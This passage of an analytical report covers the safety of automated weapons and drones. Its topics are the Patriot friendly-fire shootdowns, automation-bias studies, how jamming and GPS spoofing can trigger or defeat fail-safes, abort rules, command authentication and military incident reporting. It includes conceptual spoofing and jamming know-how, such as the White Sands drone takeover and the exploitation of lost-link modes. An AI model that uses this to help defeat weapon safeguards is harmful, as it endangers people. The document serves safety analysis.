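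The accounts also differ on what the radar detected. According to Central Command, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Each report increased confidence in the others, although all of them rested on the same mistake. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, and the interceptor, searching for a missile that did not exist, found the F/A-18 nearby.

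If the radar was tracking the jet, a supervisor might have noticed that the "missile" was flying at the speed of an aircraft. If the track was false, checking the identity of nearby aircraft might not have revealed a problem with the track, and the crew may never have known they were shooting at a plane. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

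### Stopping the missile after launch

Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and called it hindsight bias. The Washington Post quoted a Central Command spokeswoman as saying no disciplinary action was warranted.

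The timing supports Hawley. White's father told reporters that the pilot saw two missiles launch and that they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. In that time, somebody at headquarters would have needed to realise that the order had caused a launch, conclude that the target was false and get an abort command to the battery. In the invented time budget, understanding alone takes 20 seconds. An abort control is still worth having for longer engagements, but it could not have been the main safeguard here.

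After White's death the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controllers. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. The Patriots did not fire again during the invasion, but no more ballistic missiles arrived either, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done.

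### Why the crews believed the computer

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles during the 30 days it examined. Several of the 60 or so Patriot batteries had a chance to misclassify each sortie. If the whole network had classified one sortie in 4,600 as a missile, it would have produced about nine false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every warning would have been wrong about half the time, even though the system had correctly handled more than 99.9% of friendly flights.

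Crews rarely think about their work this way. A system that has been right for weeks seems reliable, and a warning symbol doesn't show how many friendly aircraft are in the sky. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of testing, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the coalition controlled Iraqi airspace, so almost any aircraft there was American or British. The Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft, only against ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles.

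A 2004 article from The Register, kept in the AI Incident Database, quotes Riggs, a reporter who watched a Patriot command post track targets that sometimes did not exist. A technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that the battery crew that shot down the Tornado needed information that did not come from the computer they were supposed to check.

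Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, units were instructed not to use its automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and the airspace over a land war is far more crowded and ambiguous. What the Army then saw as success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 led to overconfidence, and the Army went on to reduce both the training and the experience of its crews. Hawley had described the dangers of automated air defence in an unpublished paper in 1992, and an investigator later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

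*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software. Its four cases include the Patriot shootings and the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017 after problems with its navigation software, killing ten sailors. The Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on experienced operators. The two explanations are compatible. An army that has bought a system with a confusing mode can train crews to handle it, but that takes time at every posting, while a clearer display helps every crew.

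### Experiments on trust and workload

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's advice. In a simulated flight task reported in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, those participants caught it 59% of the time, while participants without an aid caught the same events 97% of the time. Both groups' gauges showed the same information, but the people with an aid had largely stopped checking them.

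Holbrook and colleagues tested whether a robot's advice would change simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw aerial images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard the robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their judgement in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another. The volunteers had no military experience and harmed nobody, so the percentages should not be applied directly to a weapon crew. But the robot changed their minds without the record of good performance that the Patriot had.

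General training in AI may not be enough for people to catch its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who were already trained in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the doctors who received correct advice. Both groups had far more time than a Patriot crew and were not under fire.

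Workload makes the problem worse. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly at 16. The researchers suggested that performance deteriorates once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. The missiles were highly automated, so the limit came from the decisions left to people. The number of vehicles a crew can supervise will differ for other systems, and a crew that can watch 12 on a quiet day may manage only two when both need a decision at once.

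Too little work is also a problem. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people cannot stay highly alert for long while nothing unusual happens. A planner who adds more vehicles to keep the supervisor awake may overload them when an emergency occurs.

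### The Oerlikon accident

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon GDF-005 anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14. The gun can follow aiming data from a computer, so early press reports raised the possibility of a software fault, while other accounts pointed to a mechanical one. A South African military board of inquiry attributed the accident to an undetected mechanical failure.

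Writers on autonomous weapons often cite Lohatla as a case of a robot gun turning on its own side. The board's finding does not support that description, and the accident is poor evidence about the risks of machine decision-making. It is good evidence about reaction time. The published rate of fire is 550 rounds a minute for each barrel, or 1,100 for the pair. If a soldier takes three seconds to recognise the fault and hit a stop control, the gun fires

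1,100 ÷ 60 × 3 = 55 rounds

Even if a supervisor reacted in half a second, the gun would fire about nine rounds first. The first round can kill, so the supervisor has effectively no time to react. Protection therefore has to be in place before the gun fires, such as solid stops that keep the barrels from swinging towards people and an empty zone around everything the barrels can reach. A stop control can reduce the number of casualties, but only if the part that carries out the stop command has not failed.

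### Where supervision works

Scharre makes the strongest case for keeping people involved. Human operators did not prevent either Patriot shooting, but they could see that something was wrong and halt the system before it shot down many more aircraft. A fully autonomous version might have repeated the Tornado error until it ran out of missiles. This is persuasive, but people had eleven days to respond to the Tornado loss and still failed to prevent the second shooting. Supervision worked better when people had days to change the rules for the whole force than when they had seconds to catch an individual mistake.

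More human control does not always reduce mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. CNAS attributes the error to overloaded commanders facing aircraft and gunboats at once. Better software might have helped them. Hawley also accepts automation for the large raids that Patriot's automatic mode is meant to handle. The useful comparison is between a person and a machine doing the same task with the same information and time.

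Supervision is most likely to work when events move slowly, the weapon's authority is narrow and the crew has practised rejecting bad advice. A slow pace gives the supervisor time to get information from another source, and a weapon with narrow authority can make fewer kinds of mistake. The table applies these conditions to five designs. The entries are engineering judgements.

| Design | Pace | Authority | Can a supervisor prevent a wrong attack? |
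|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that circles until an operator approves an attack | Minutes, and waiting usually costs little | One target | Usually, with a working link and a current picture |
| Boat that finds sea mines and asks before destroying one | Minutes or hours | One marked object | Usually |
| Patriot in semi-automatic mode against aircraft | About a minute in the Tornado case | Broad, unless its criteria match the local threat | Sometimes, if the crew has outside information |
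| Patriot in automatic mode in airspace shared with friendly aircraft | Seconds after launch | Broad | Rarely |
| Ship's gun against missiles, in a sector closed to aircraft | Seconds | Narrow | Rarely, but the closed sector leaves few wrong targets |

The ship's gun may still be acceptable even though it acts too fast for a supervisor to stop it in time. Its safety comes from the closed sector, and the supervisor's useful role is to confirm beforehand that the sector is empty and to switch the gun off when it is not. Commanders could similarly limit what Patriot may engage by loading data on only the missile types the enemy owns and, as the Defense Science Board recommended, by giving returning aircraft safe corridors. CNA (2018), from an American military research organisation, likewise treats good practices as a collective safety net, so that less depends on the last person in the sequence.

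Training is the hardest condition to verify. After 2003 the Army added scenarios like the two shootings and taught crews to question the computer's classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer, that soldiers left these jobs before becoming fully proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work.

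Misidentification has continued in other systems too. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members ejected, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s on 1 March 2026 without killing anyone. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) found that reports still differed on whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, so that case can't yet be blamed on automation.

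An armed force can test its supervisors during exercises by inserting false targets without warning, some with a failed transponder or a missing data link, and timing each step from the supervisor noticing a false target to the weapon responding. As with the mine mechanisms, about 30 successes in a row would support a failure rate of no more than 10%, which may still be far too high for a weapon that could shoot down an airliner. The result applies only to the crews tested, so the force has to repeat the test as soldiers move on and whenever the software or the display changes.

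## Can an enemy trigger or defeat the fail-safe?

A supervisor who spots a wrong attack in time still needs a working link to stop it, and an enemy has good reason to break that link. Engineers design most civilian fail-safes for accidental faults, and few people would gain from deliberately cutting the power to a lift. In war, if a weapon stops whenever it loses its link, an enemy who discovers this will jam the link. If the weapon stops only on command, the enemy will try to forge or block the command.

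Unarmed systems have the same problem. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026) describes Ukrainian ground robots that carry supplies and wounded soldiers through a zone 20 to 30 km deep, where drones can find and attack anything that moves. The robots are limited mainly by unreliable communication links. A driverless vehicle among friendly troops should usually brake at once, but a robot that stops under jamming with a wounded soldier aboard is an easy target.

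### What should silence mean?

Designers can make a weapon check whether a message is genuine. They also have to decide what the weapon does when no message arrives, and an enemy can exploit whatever they choose.

| Design | Enemy jams the link | Enemy forges a message |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon attacks only while permission keeps arriving | It stops, so jamming triggers the fail-safe | A false permission keeps it attacking |
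| The weapon attacks until a stop command arrives | It continues, so jamming defeats the fail-safe | A false stop command halts it |
| Each permission expires after a set time | It continues until the permission expires, then stops | A false renewal keeps it attacking |

Checking the sender's identity protects against forgery but not jamming. Giving the weapon a permission to attack that expires limits the damage from jamming. If each permission lasts 30 seconds, shorter interruptions have no effect, and a weapon cut off from its operator can keep attacking for at most 30 seconds. A longer permission makes jamming less useful to the enemy but leaves the operator without control for longer.

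### The drone that Iran captured

In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost undamaged RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone operated by the CIA. An anonymous Iranian engineer claimed that his country had captured it by exploiting its lost-link routine. He said that jamming cut the drone off from its operators, that it switched to autopilot to fly back to its base in Afghanistan, and that false satellite-navigation signals then made it land in Iran. Experts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* thought this would have required overcoming at least three major technical hurdles, and probably many more.

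The US military attributed the loss of the drone to a malfunction, according to Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane*. A senior American official told Fox News that the Iranian hacking claim was "ludicrous".

No public evidence proves either account. Inside GNSS noted the following year that neither the CIA nor the Department of Defense had explained how Iran got the drone. Slight damage to the undercarriage suggests a rough landing but does not show why the drone came down there. The main technical objection to Iran's account is that the drone probably used encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to fake. Some experts suggested it might have been programmed to switch to unencrypted civilian signals when it lost the military ones, but this is conjecture. WIRED's *Iran’s Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) judged the claim plausible but much harder to carry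 out than Iran implied.

Even if the story is false, it describes a weakness that designers can look for. An emergency mode may rely on fewer or weaker sources of information than normal flight, so an enemy could make the drone easier to deceive by triggering the emergency.

The story also shows why peacetime failure rates are a poor guide. Suppose the link fails by accident on one flight in 100 and navigation on one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will happen on only one flight in 100,000, and a designer might reasonably ignore that case. But an enemy who attacks both systems can deliberately create a common-cause failure, in which both fail together, on the flight that matters most.

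### The University of Texas demonstrations

Six months after the RQ-170's capture, a team from the University of Texas at Austin showed that false navigation signals could take over a civilian drone. The university's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration of such a takeover.

The main test took place on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The target was a Hornet Mini, a ten-pound helicopter drone of a type that police forces used. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the team transmitted false GPS signals from a hilltop about 620 metres away while the drone hovered. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its flight controller made it descend. A safety pilot took over when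 the drone was about ten feet above the ground, according to Humphreys's testimony in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Using Unmanned Aerial Systems Within the Homeland* (2013).

The test did not reproduce what Iran claimed to have done, because it used unencrypted civilian signals and the safety pilot's controls still worked. Shepard and colleagues also wrote that making a drone crash is far easier than steering it precisely, which is another reason to doubt that Iran guided the RQ-170 to a landing.

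In the test, the Hornet Mini's receiver had a standard function that discards any satellite signal inconsistent with the rest, but it didn't help because the false signals were all consistent with one another. The drone's software also combined the satellite data with readings from an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors, but the false signals still shifted the result. Extra sensors therefore protect a drone only if its software can detect that one source is wrong and stop using it.

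### How jamming in Ukraine has encouraged autonomy

Small attack drones in Ukraine often lose their radio link in the last few hundred metres because jamming or the ground blocks the signal. Manufacturers have responded with guidance modules, which add a camera and a small computer to the drone's normal electronics. The pilot chooses a target and hands control to the module for the final approach. At 60 km/h a drone covers 300 metres in 18 seconds, so the pilot's approval is still recent when the drone hits.

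Kostiuk and colleagues distinguish basic modules, which follow a patch of contrast in the picture, from advanced ones, which classify objects. A contrast tracker will keep following a truck when medics run up to it. A classifier could in principle detect the medics, but only if its designers had trained it to recognise them and to break off.

Jamming also disrupts navigation. In a single interview for the same study, experts said that the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, fell from 70% to 6% under Russian jamming at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Such a drop would help explain why makers want navigation that does not need satellites. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose device became obsolete within three months. The team's next product was a camera-based system that lets a drone continue its mission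 when jamming has cut all its radio and satellite-navigation links.

By 2026 a growing share of Ukrainian strike drones could lock onto a target without a live connection to a pilot, according to Euromaidan Press. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes military AI there as still mainly "human-in-the-loop". Both can be true if a person selects the target and the machine finishes the attack, which is how Kostiuk and colleagues describe most current use. Russia's V2U reportedly already goes further, and Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can identify up to 64 types of military target by itself.

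People can still make the final decision to attack when the enemy is jamming radio signals. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. Jammers cannot interrupt the signal in the cable, so the operator can see the target and call off the attack until the last moment. Typical ranges were 15 to 25 km in January 2026, and later reports mention 40 to 50 km. The weight of the spool reduces the amount of explosives a drone can carry, and the cable can catch on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns.

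Ordinary radio links have also held up better than the push for autonomy might suggest. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* found that interference with control links had not disabled Ukraine's small-drone force, and that the video signal was more vulnerable than the control link. Losing video alone still undermines human control, because the operator can send a stop command but cannot tell when one is needed.

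### What does an abort rule cost?

Suppose 100 drones each set out to attack a target that an operator has approved, and 40 lose their link before impact, 30 of them in the last 30 seconds and ten several minutes earlier. These figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose also that in 2% of the late losses and 20% of the early ones, something important has changed since approval, such as a civilian bus stopping beside the target. If the drones may choose new targets, suppose they choose wrongly 10% of the time. The table counts only wrong strikes that follow a lost link.

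| Policy after a lost link | Attacks carried out | Missions given up | Expected wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Continue against the approved target if the approval is less than 30 seconds old | 90 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Continue against the approved target, however old the approval | 100 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Continue and select targets | 100 | 0 | 4 |

Replacing the abort rule with the 30-second rule allows 30 more attacks and adds 0.6 wrong strikes, or one for every 50 extra attacks. Removing the time limit allows another ten attacks but adds two wrong strikes, or one for every five extra attacks. Letting the drones select targets allows no more attacks here and adds 1.4 wrong strikes. It would allow more if the approved targets often drove away, but the drones would then be attacking things that no person had looked at.

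The enemy will also adapt to whichever policy it faces. If the drones abort when they lose their link, jamming is very effective. Raising the share of lost links from 40% to 80% would cut the number of attacks from 60 to 20, and carrying out 100 attacks would take 500 sorties instead of 167. Under the 30-second rule, with the same proportions of early and late losses, the extra jamming would only reduce attacks from 90 to 80, but it would double expected wrong strikes to 1.2. Against drones that select their own targets, the enemy would gain more from using decoys or parking its vehicles among civilian ones than from jamming, so the 10% error rate would probably rise.

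Even a low error rate can produce many wrong strikes when armies use so many drones. Molloy reports that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025. If half of them flew attacks, the invented rate of 0.6 wrong strikes per 100 sorties would produce about 600 wrong strikes a month.

For most short-range attack drones, the 30-second rule looks like the best default. But the 2% chance of a change is probably too low for a busy street and too high for a warship on the open sea. Commanders should therefore be able to shorten the limit or order an abort before launch.

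### Defences

A weapon can check that a command is genuine with a secret key it shares with its operator. The control station calculates a short code from the key, the command and a message number, and the weapon repeats the calculation. If the codes differ, the weapon ignores the command. The number rises with each message, so an enemy cannot record a genuine command and reuse it. With a 64-bit code, a single random guess has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right. Each weapon should have its own key, so that an enemy who extracts the key from one wreck cannot command the whole fleet.

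Stop commands can be less restricted than attack orders, because a false stop usually wastes a mission while a false attack order may kill people. Designers can therefore let several authorised posts, each with its own key, stop a weapon, but let only one order it to attack. A faulty key is then less likely to prevent the rightful operators from stopping the weapon.

A navigation cross-check compares the satellite position with an independent source, such as motion sensors or a camera that matches the ground to a stored map. It detects only errors larger than the uncertainty of the second source. If the motion sensors may have drifted by 200 metres, a false position 150 metres from the true one will pass the check, so the drone's boundary margin has to allow for such errors. Digital signatures on the satellite signals would also help, but the civilian proposals that Shepard and colleagues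 reviewed in 2012 left five minutes between checks of each satellite, long enough for a drone flying at 30 m/s to cover 9 km.

Shepard and colleagues proposed that larger civilian drones pass four standard attack scenarios in a laboratory. A navigation system would pass each scenario if it was unaffected or detected the attack. Detection helps only if the drone can then navigate another way. Humphreys warned Congress that even the best defences are not foolproof.

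Tamper protection makes it harder for an enemy to learn from or alter a captured weapon. The Department of Defense requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity appropriate to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or outside interference. A weapon might erase its cryptographic keys when somebody opens the case. Designers should store the flight records separately, or the same mechanism could destroy the evidence accident investigators need.

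A fail-safe that removes a drone's authority to attack before its ability to move also makes jamming less useful to an enemy. The force loses an attack, but the drone can leave the jammed area. If it landed immediately, the enemy could use jamming to capture it. Defensive guns are an exception, because an enemy could jam one to stop it firing just before launching a missile.

All these defences can go out of date. American policy requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", and an autonomous weapon that needed senior approval may need it again if its makers modify it for substantially different enemy countermeasures. One of Molloy's interviewees said that changes occur weekly in Ukraine. The enemy may be using different jamming by summer from the kind a fail-safe was tested against in spring. Testers therefore need current information from the front, and they have to attack the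 link and the navigation together.

### Should a wartime weapon have a remote stop?

There is a serious case for leaving out a stop command, because any channel that can stop a weapon gives the enemy something to attack. A stolen key or a software flaw might let the enemy disable hundreds of weapons during a battle. Jamming may also block the command when the operator needs it. A weapon bought from abroad adds a political risk, because the supplier may keep a way to disable it. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a similar weakness in Ukraine's use of commercial satellites, where dependence on one provider and location-based limits on service can affect military operations.

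These arguments are strong against a single command that stops a whole fleet and against letting a supplier hold the keys, but much weaker against a stop command that works on one weapon at a time, with keys that only its users hold. Jamming also does not block every link. In the invented example, 60 of the 100 drones stayed connected, and an operator who learned that the target was a hospital could have stopped any of them.

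Without a remote stop, nobody can halt the weapon if a wrong grid reference or software fault is discovered after launch, or if a ceasefire begins. This matters most for weapons that stay active for a long time, so a drone that searches for six hours should have a remote stop. If jamming or the need for stealth makes it impractical to maintain a link for the whole flight, the weapon should have a much shorter active life and a search area that its users have checked for civilians.

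## What counts as an incident, and who must report and investigate it?

When a drone stops responding to its operators' commands, the cause may be jamming, a software fault or a crew error. At first nobody can tell which, but the unit still has to decide where to report the event. The American armed forces have at least five channels for such reports, each with its own criteria for reporting and its own investigators. If operators lose control of a machine but it harms nobody, the event may not clearly belong in any of them.

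### Five channels for one event

The armed forces call an accident a mishap and sort mishaps into classes by injury and cost. Class A, the most serious, covers any death, permanent total disability, destroyed aircraft or damage above a set sum. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009) raised that sum from $1 million to $2 million from October 2009, and set the lower limits of Class B and Class C at $500,000 and $50,000. The most recent well-documented increase, in October 2019, moved the three limits to $2.5 million, $600,000 and $60,000. Class D starts at $25,000.

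The other channels don't depend on the repair bill.

| Channel | What starts it | First deadline | Who leads | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mishap | Injury, or damage above a cost limit | Immediate notice in the worst cases | A safety board or investigator | Commanders and safety staff; the public gets a separate report on many serious aircraft accidents |
| Law of war | Credible information about a possible violation | Immediately | The commander, or criminal investigators if they suspect a crime | The chain of command and military lawyers |
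| Civilian harm | A report from any source that an operation may have harmed civilians | Promptly | The command that ran the operation | Senior commanders; Congress receives an annual report |
| Cyber | Suspected intrusion or tampering | Minutes to hours for serious cases on military networks; 72 hours for contractors | Network defenders | Cyber Command and, where needed, counter-intelligence staff |
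| Weapon defect | Equipment that fails to meet its specification | About a day if the defect could kill | The office that manages the equipment, with the manufacturer | Engineers and other units that use the equipment |

Suppose jamming cuts a drone's link, a software fault stops it from turning back, and its munition hits a bus. All five channels could apply. Lawyers would ask whether the commander took proper precautions, cyber staff would look for an intruder, and engineers would test the software. Each group might answer its own question correctly while nobody reconstructed the whole sequence of events. A shared case number and one officer responsible for the full timeline would solve much of this problem with little extra work.

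The correct reporting channel depends on why control was lost, which only an investigation can establish. American mishap rules exclude losses from direct enemy action. A unit that blames jamming for a missing drone can therefore record a combat loss, and no safety board will look for any software fault that kept the drone from flying home. In a war where most flights meet some jamming, units will usually be able to give this explanation, and it will often be right. It would be safer to treat every unexplained loss of control as a mishap until recorded data show otherwise.

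The civilian-harm channel may also be weaker in practice. It is based on a December 2023 instruction, and in 2025 the press reported that the Pentagon planned to close the offices that supported it.

British military aviation requires reports on a wider range of events. Aircrew, engineers and controllers report events that endangered, or could have endangered, an aircraft or people, and near misses go into the same system as crashes. The Defence Accident Investigation Branch examines the serious ones, and the Defence Safety Authority can convene a service inquiry, which establishes what happened without assigning blame. The Ministry of Defence normally publishes the inquiry's report with sensitive parts removed. Suspected crimes go to the service police instead, so the British also have to decide early whether they are dealing with a suspected crime.

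### The Reaper heading for Tajikistan

On 13 September 2009 the crew of an armed MQ-9 Reaper, a large American attack drone, lost "positive control" of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* explains the term as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. The drone flew on towards Tajikistan. A spokesman told Air & Space Magazine (*Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*) that commanders ordered it shot down only after exhausting all options for regaining control.

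An F-15E fighter then hit the drone's engine with a missile. The controller regained the link at the last minute and deliberately steered the drone into a remote mountainside, according to *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010), which drew on a New York Times story about leaked Pentagon documents. The U.S. Air Force's original announcement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, mentioned only "proactive measures" by a crewed aircraft. It reported no civilian injuries or damage to civilian property at the site.

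The announcement gave no mishap class. When Harwood asked about the cause, the Air Force's spokesman called the loss an "aircraft mishap", although the Air Force had brought the drone down on purpose and could have treated the loss as something other than an accident. Under the rule in force that month, the mishap was Class A because the aircraft was destroyed. It would also have been Class A on cost, since a Reaper was worth far more than the $1 million threshold.

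The Air Force promised a board to investigate the loss of the Reaper. A Predator drone had crashed in Afghanistan nine days before the Reaper was lost, and within five months the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2010) attributed that crash to a mechanical failure. The Reaper's entry in Drone Wars UK's *Drone crash database* cites a press report and gives only "lost link", which doesn't explain why the drone failed to follow its lost-link plan. An official report on the Reaper may still exist, because the database also leaves out the Air Force report on the Predator.

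Even a Class A mishap may not appear in the published totals. *Air Force finishes safest flying year* (Walker, 2009), an Air Force article, reported 17 Class A mishaps and eight destroyed aircraft for fiscal 2009, which ended 17 days after the Reaper crashed. Drone Wars UK lists 19 dated crashes of Air Force Predators, Reapers and a Global Hawk in the same twelve months. Not every crash destroyed the aircraft, but the Air Force totals probably excluded drones.

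### Classing events by lost control

If the Reaper's crew had regained the link ten minutes earlier and landed it undamaged, with no injury or repair bill, the event would have fallen below all four classes, even though the failure would have been just as dangerous up to that point. The Air Force has a further category, Class E, for events with little or no damage that still seem worth studying, but these receive much less scrutiny than Class A mishaps.

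Damage can also make an ordinary breakdown look like the more important event. In August 2025 the US lost an expensive Reaper drone in the Middle East, although its operators never stopped steering it. A damaged wire had cut off its fuel. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) reports that the crew flew it without power for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing, and that US forces then destroyed it.

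A class based on control would depend on whether operators could command the machine, whether it was armed, whether it left its permitted area or was about to, and what stopped it. The table applies both methods to five events, of which the second and last are hypothetical.

| Event | Class by injury and cost | What a control class would record |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper shot down, 2009 | A | Armed; lost-link plan failed; about to leave the country; needed outside force to stop it |
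| Same Reaper, had the crew landed it safely | None | Armed; lost-link plan failed; about to leave the country; crew regained control |
| Fire Scout that flew towards Washington, 2010 | None | Unarmed; lost-link plan failed; entered restricted airspace; a second control station regained control |
| Reaper with a cut fuel supply, 2025 | A | No loss of control |
| $20,000 drone that picks a bus before its supervisor aborts | None | Armed; wrong target; stop command worked |

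For the 2009 Reaper, a control record would also need to include how long the aircraft was out of contact, the state of its weapons and its distance from the border. These details matter more to the next crew than the price of the aircraft, but the published accounts include none of them.

Cheap drones make the problem worse. A destroyed aircraft is automatically Class A unless it is a drone of up to about 1,320 pounds, which is classified only by injury and cost. If a software fault sends forty $20,000 drones out of control, one a day on forty different days, each loss falls below Class D. If all forty were lost at once, the $800,000 loss would be Class B.

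Units could not investigate every dropped link, because some systems lose contact several times an hour. A drone that loses contact, circles as planned and reconnects needs only a log entry. Units should file a report when a system departs from its planned behavior, for example when a drone fails to turn back, a weapon stays live when it should lock, or a stop command doesn't work. Some units would still under-report, because a near miss that causes no damage is easy to hide. Automatic checks of flight logs would catch some of those cases.

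### The first hours

The first task is to make the system safe by keeping people away, disarming the weapon if specialists can reach it and guarding the site. In a war, this can conflict with finding the cause. Friendly ground forces destroyed what remained of the Predator lost in September 2009, which had carried a Hellfire missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Crew Ordered to Crash MQ-9 in Africa in June 2020* reports that when an American Reaper developed a catastrophic fuel leak, its crew crashed it as hard as possible so that nobody could recover it. Keeping technology from an enemy is a good reason to destroy a wreck, but because investigators then can't count on a recorder inside the aircraft, the system should send its most important data to the control station during flight.

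Whoever secures the equipment should stop it from overwriting its records. Restarting a control station to see whether it works may erase evidence of why it failed. Technicians should copy the logs at both ends of the link, along with the software version, classifier, map, target library and mission file. American contractors who report a cyber incident must keep images of affected systems for at least 90 days, which is too short for many accident inquiries. For example, almost a year passed between the Reaper's forced landing in August 2025 and press coverage of the findings.

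The mission file can matter as much as the software. A U.S. Air Force inquiry into another lost Reaper found that the landing crew had just taken over from the mission crew and had tried and failed to send the drone a new emergency route. Unintentional interference then cut the signal from the drone. About a minute later, the crew followed procedure and cut the uplink to make the drone fly its emergency route. The only route it had stored was the mission crew's, which took it away from the airfield with its transmitters off. The drone didn't have enough fuel to complete that route and return, and it crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the interference began. The software apparently worked as designed, so an investigator who kept the software but lost the stored route could have searched for a bug that didn't exist.

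Other units using the same version need a warning before anyone knows the cause. If a fault appears once in 500 flights and the fleet makes 100 flights a day, it would appear about six more times during a 30-day inquiry. The first warning can be short, giving the version, what the machine did, the conditions at the time and which details remain unconfirmed. Whether to suspend those units' flights is a separate decision.

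Investigators should interview crew members separately and soon, before the crew members watch the recording or compare accounts. They should ask what each person saw, what they thought it meant and what they expected the machine to do. A recording can show that a warning appeared, but not whether anybody noticed it. A large drone may have two crews on different continents, and investigators will find a fault in the handover between them only if they speak to both.

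### What the recorder has to hold

A recorder should let investigators tell whether operator error, sensor error, a software fault or interference caused an incident. The table lists the minimum data needed to identify each cause, based on engineering judgement.

| Explanation | Data needed | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator error | Every control movement, the screen as the operator saw it, voice recordings | The display was correct and the operator gave the wrong command |
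| Sensor error | Raw sensor readings and the machine's interpretation of them | One sensor disagrees with independent ones |
| Software fault | Version, inputs, internal mode, confidence scores, chosen action | The same inputs produce the same wrong action in a test |
| Interference | Signal strength, noise, rejected messages, satellite-navigation quality | Noise rises or suspicious messages arrive just before the failure |

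Without a record of the physical controls, investigators could easily blame the wrong party. According to an Air Force inquiry quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, whose entries users can edit, a control station sent erroneous commands to a Reaper that was lost in 2019. A log of those commands alone would have looked like a pilot's mistake, but the inquiry named poorly restrained metal hardware in the console and limitations in the software's fault logic as contributing factors.

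The reverse can happen too. Air Education and Training Command's *Road to Wings Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2020) describes a case in which a pilot responded to a warning about the flaps by moving the wrong lever, which cut off the fuel. The crew then treated the result as an engine failure. Recorded lever positions showed the actual cause, and the Air Force later added a warning to the pilot's display.

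All these records need a common clock. If the aircraft's clock is two seconds behind the station's and a command takes one second to arrive, the logs may show the aircraft carrying out the command before it was sent. One U.S. Air Force report illustrates the detail that good timing allows. A Reaper touched down at 02:02:11, and its station lost the uplink three seconds later. The crew heard a beep and saw a red warning, the camera switched to infrared, and the aircraft started its automatic lost-link response.

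Storage limits no longer justify leaving data out. Recording 1,000 four-byte values 50 times a second produces 720 megabytes an hour, or about 14 gigabytes in a 20-hour flight. Video adds perhaps 36 gigabytes at modest quality. A small attack drone destroys its recorder, so it should at least transmit the image that led to its final decision, its software version and the time since its last approval.

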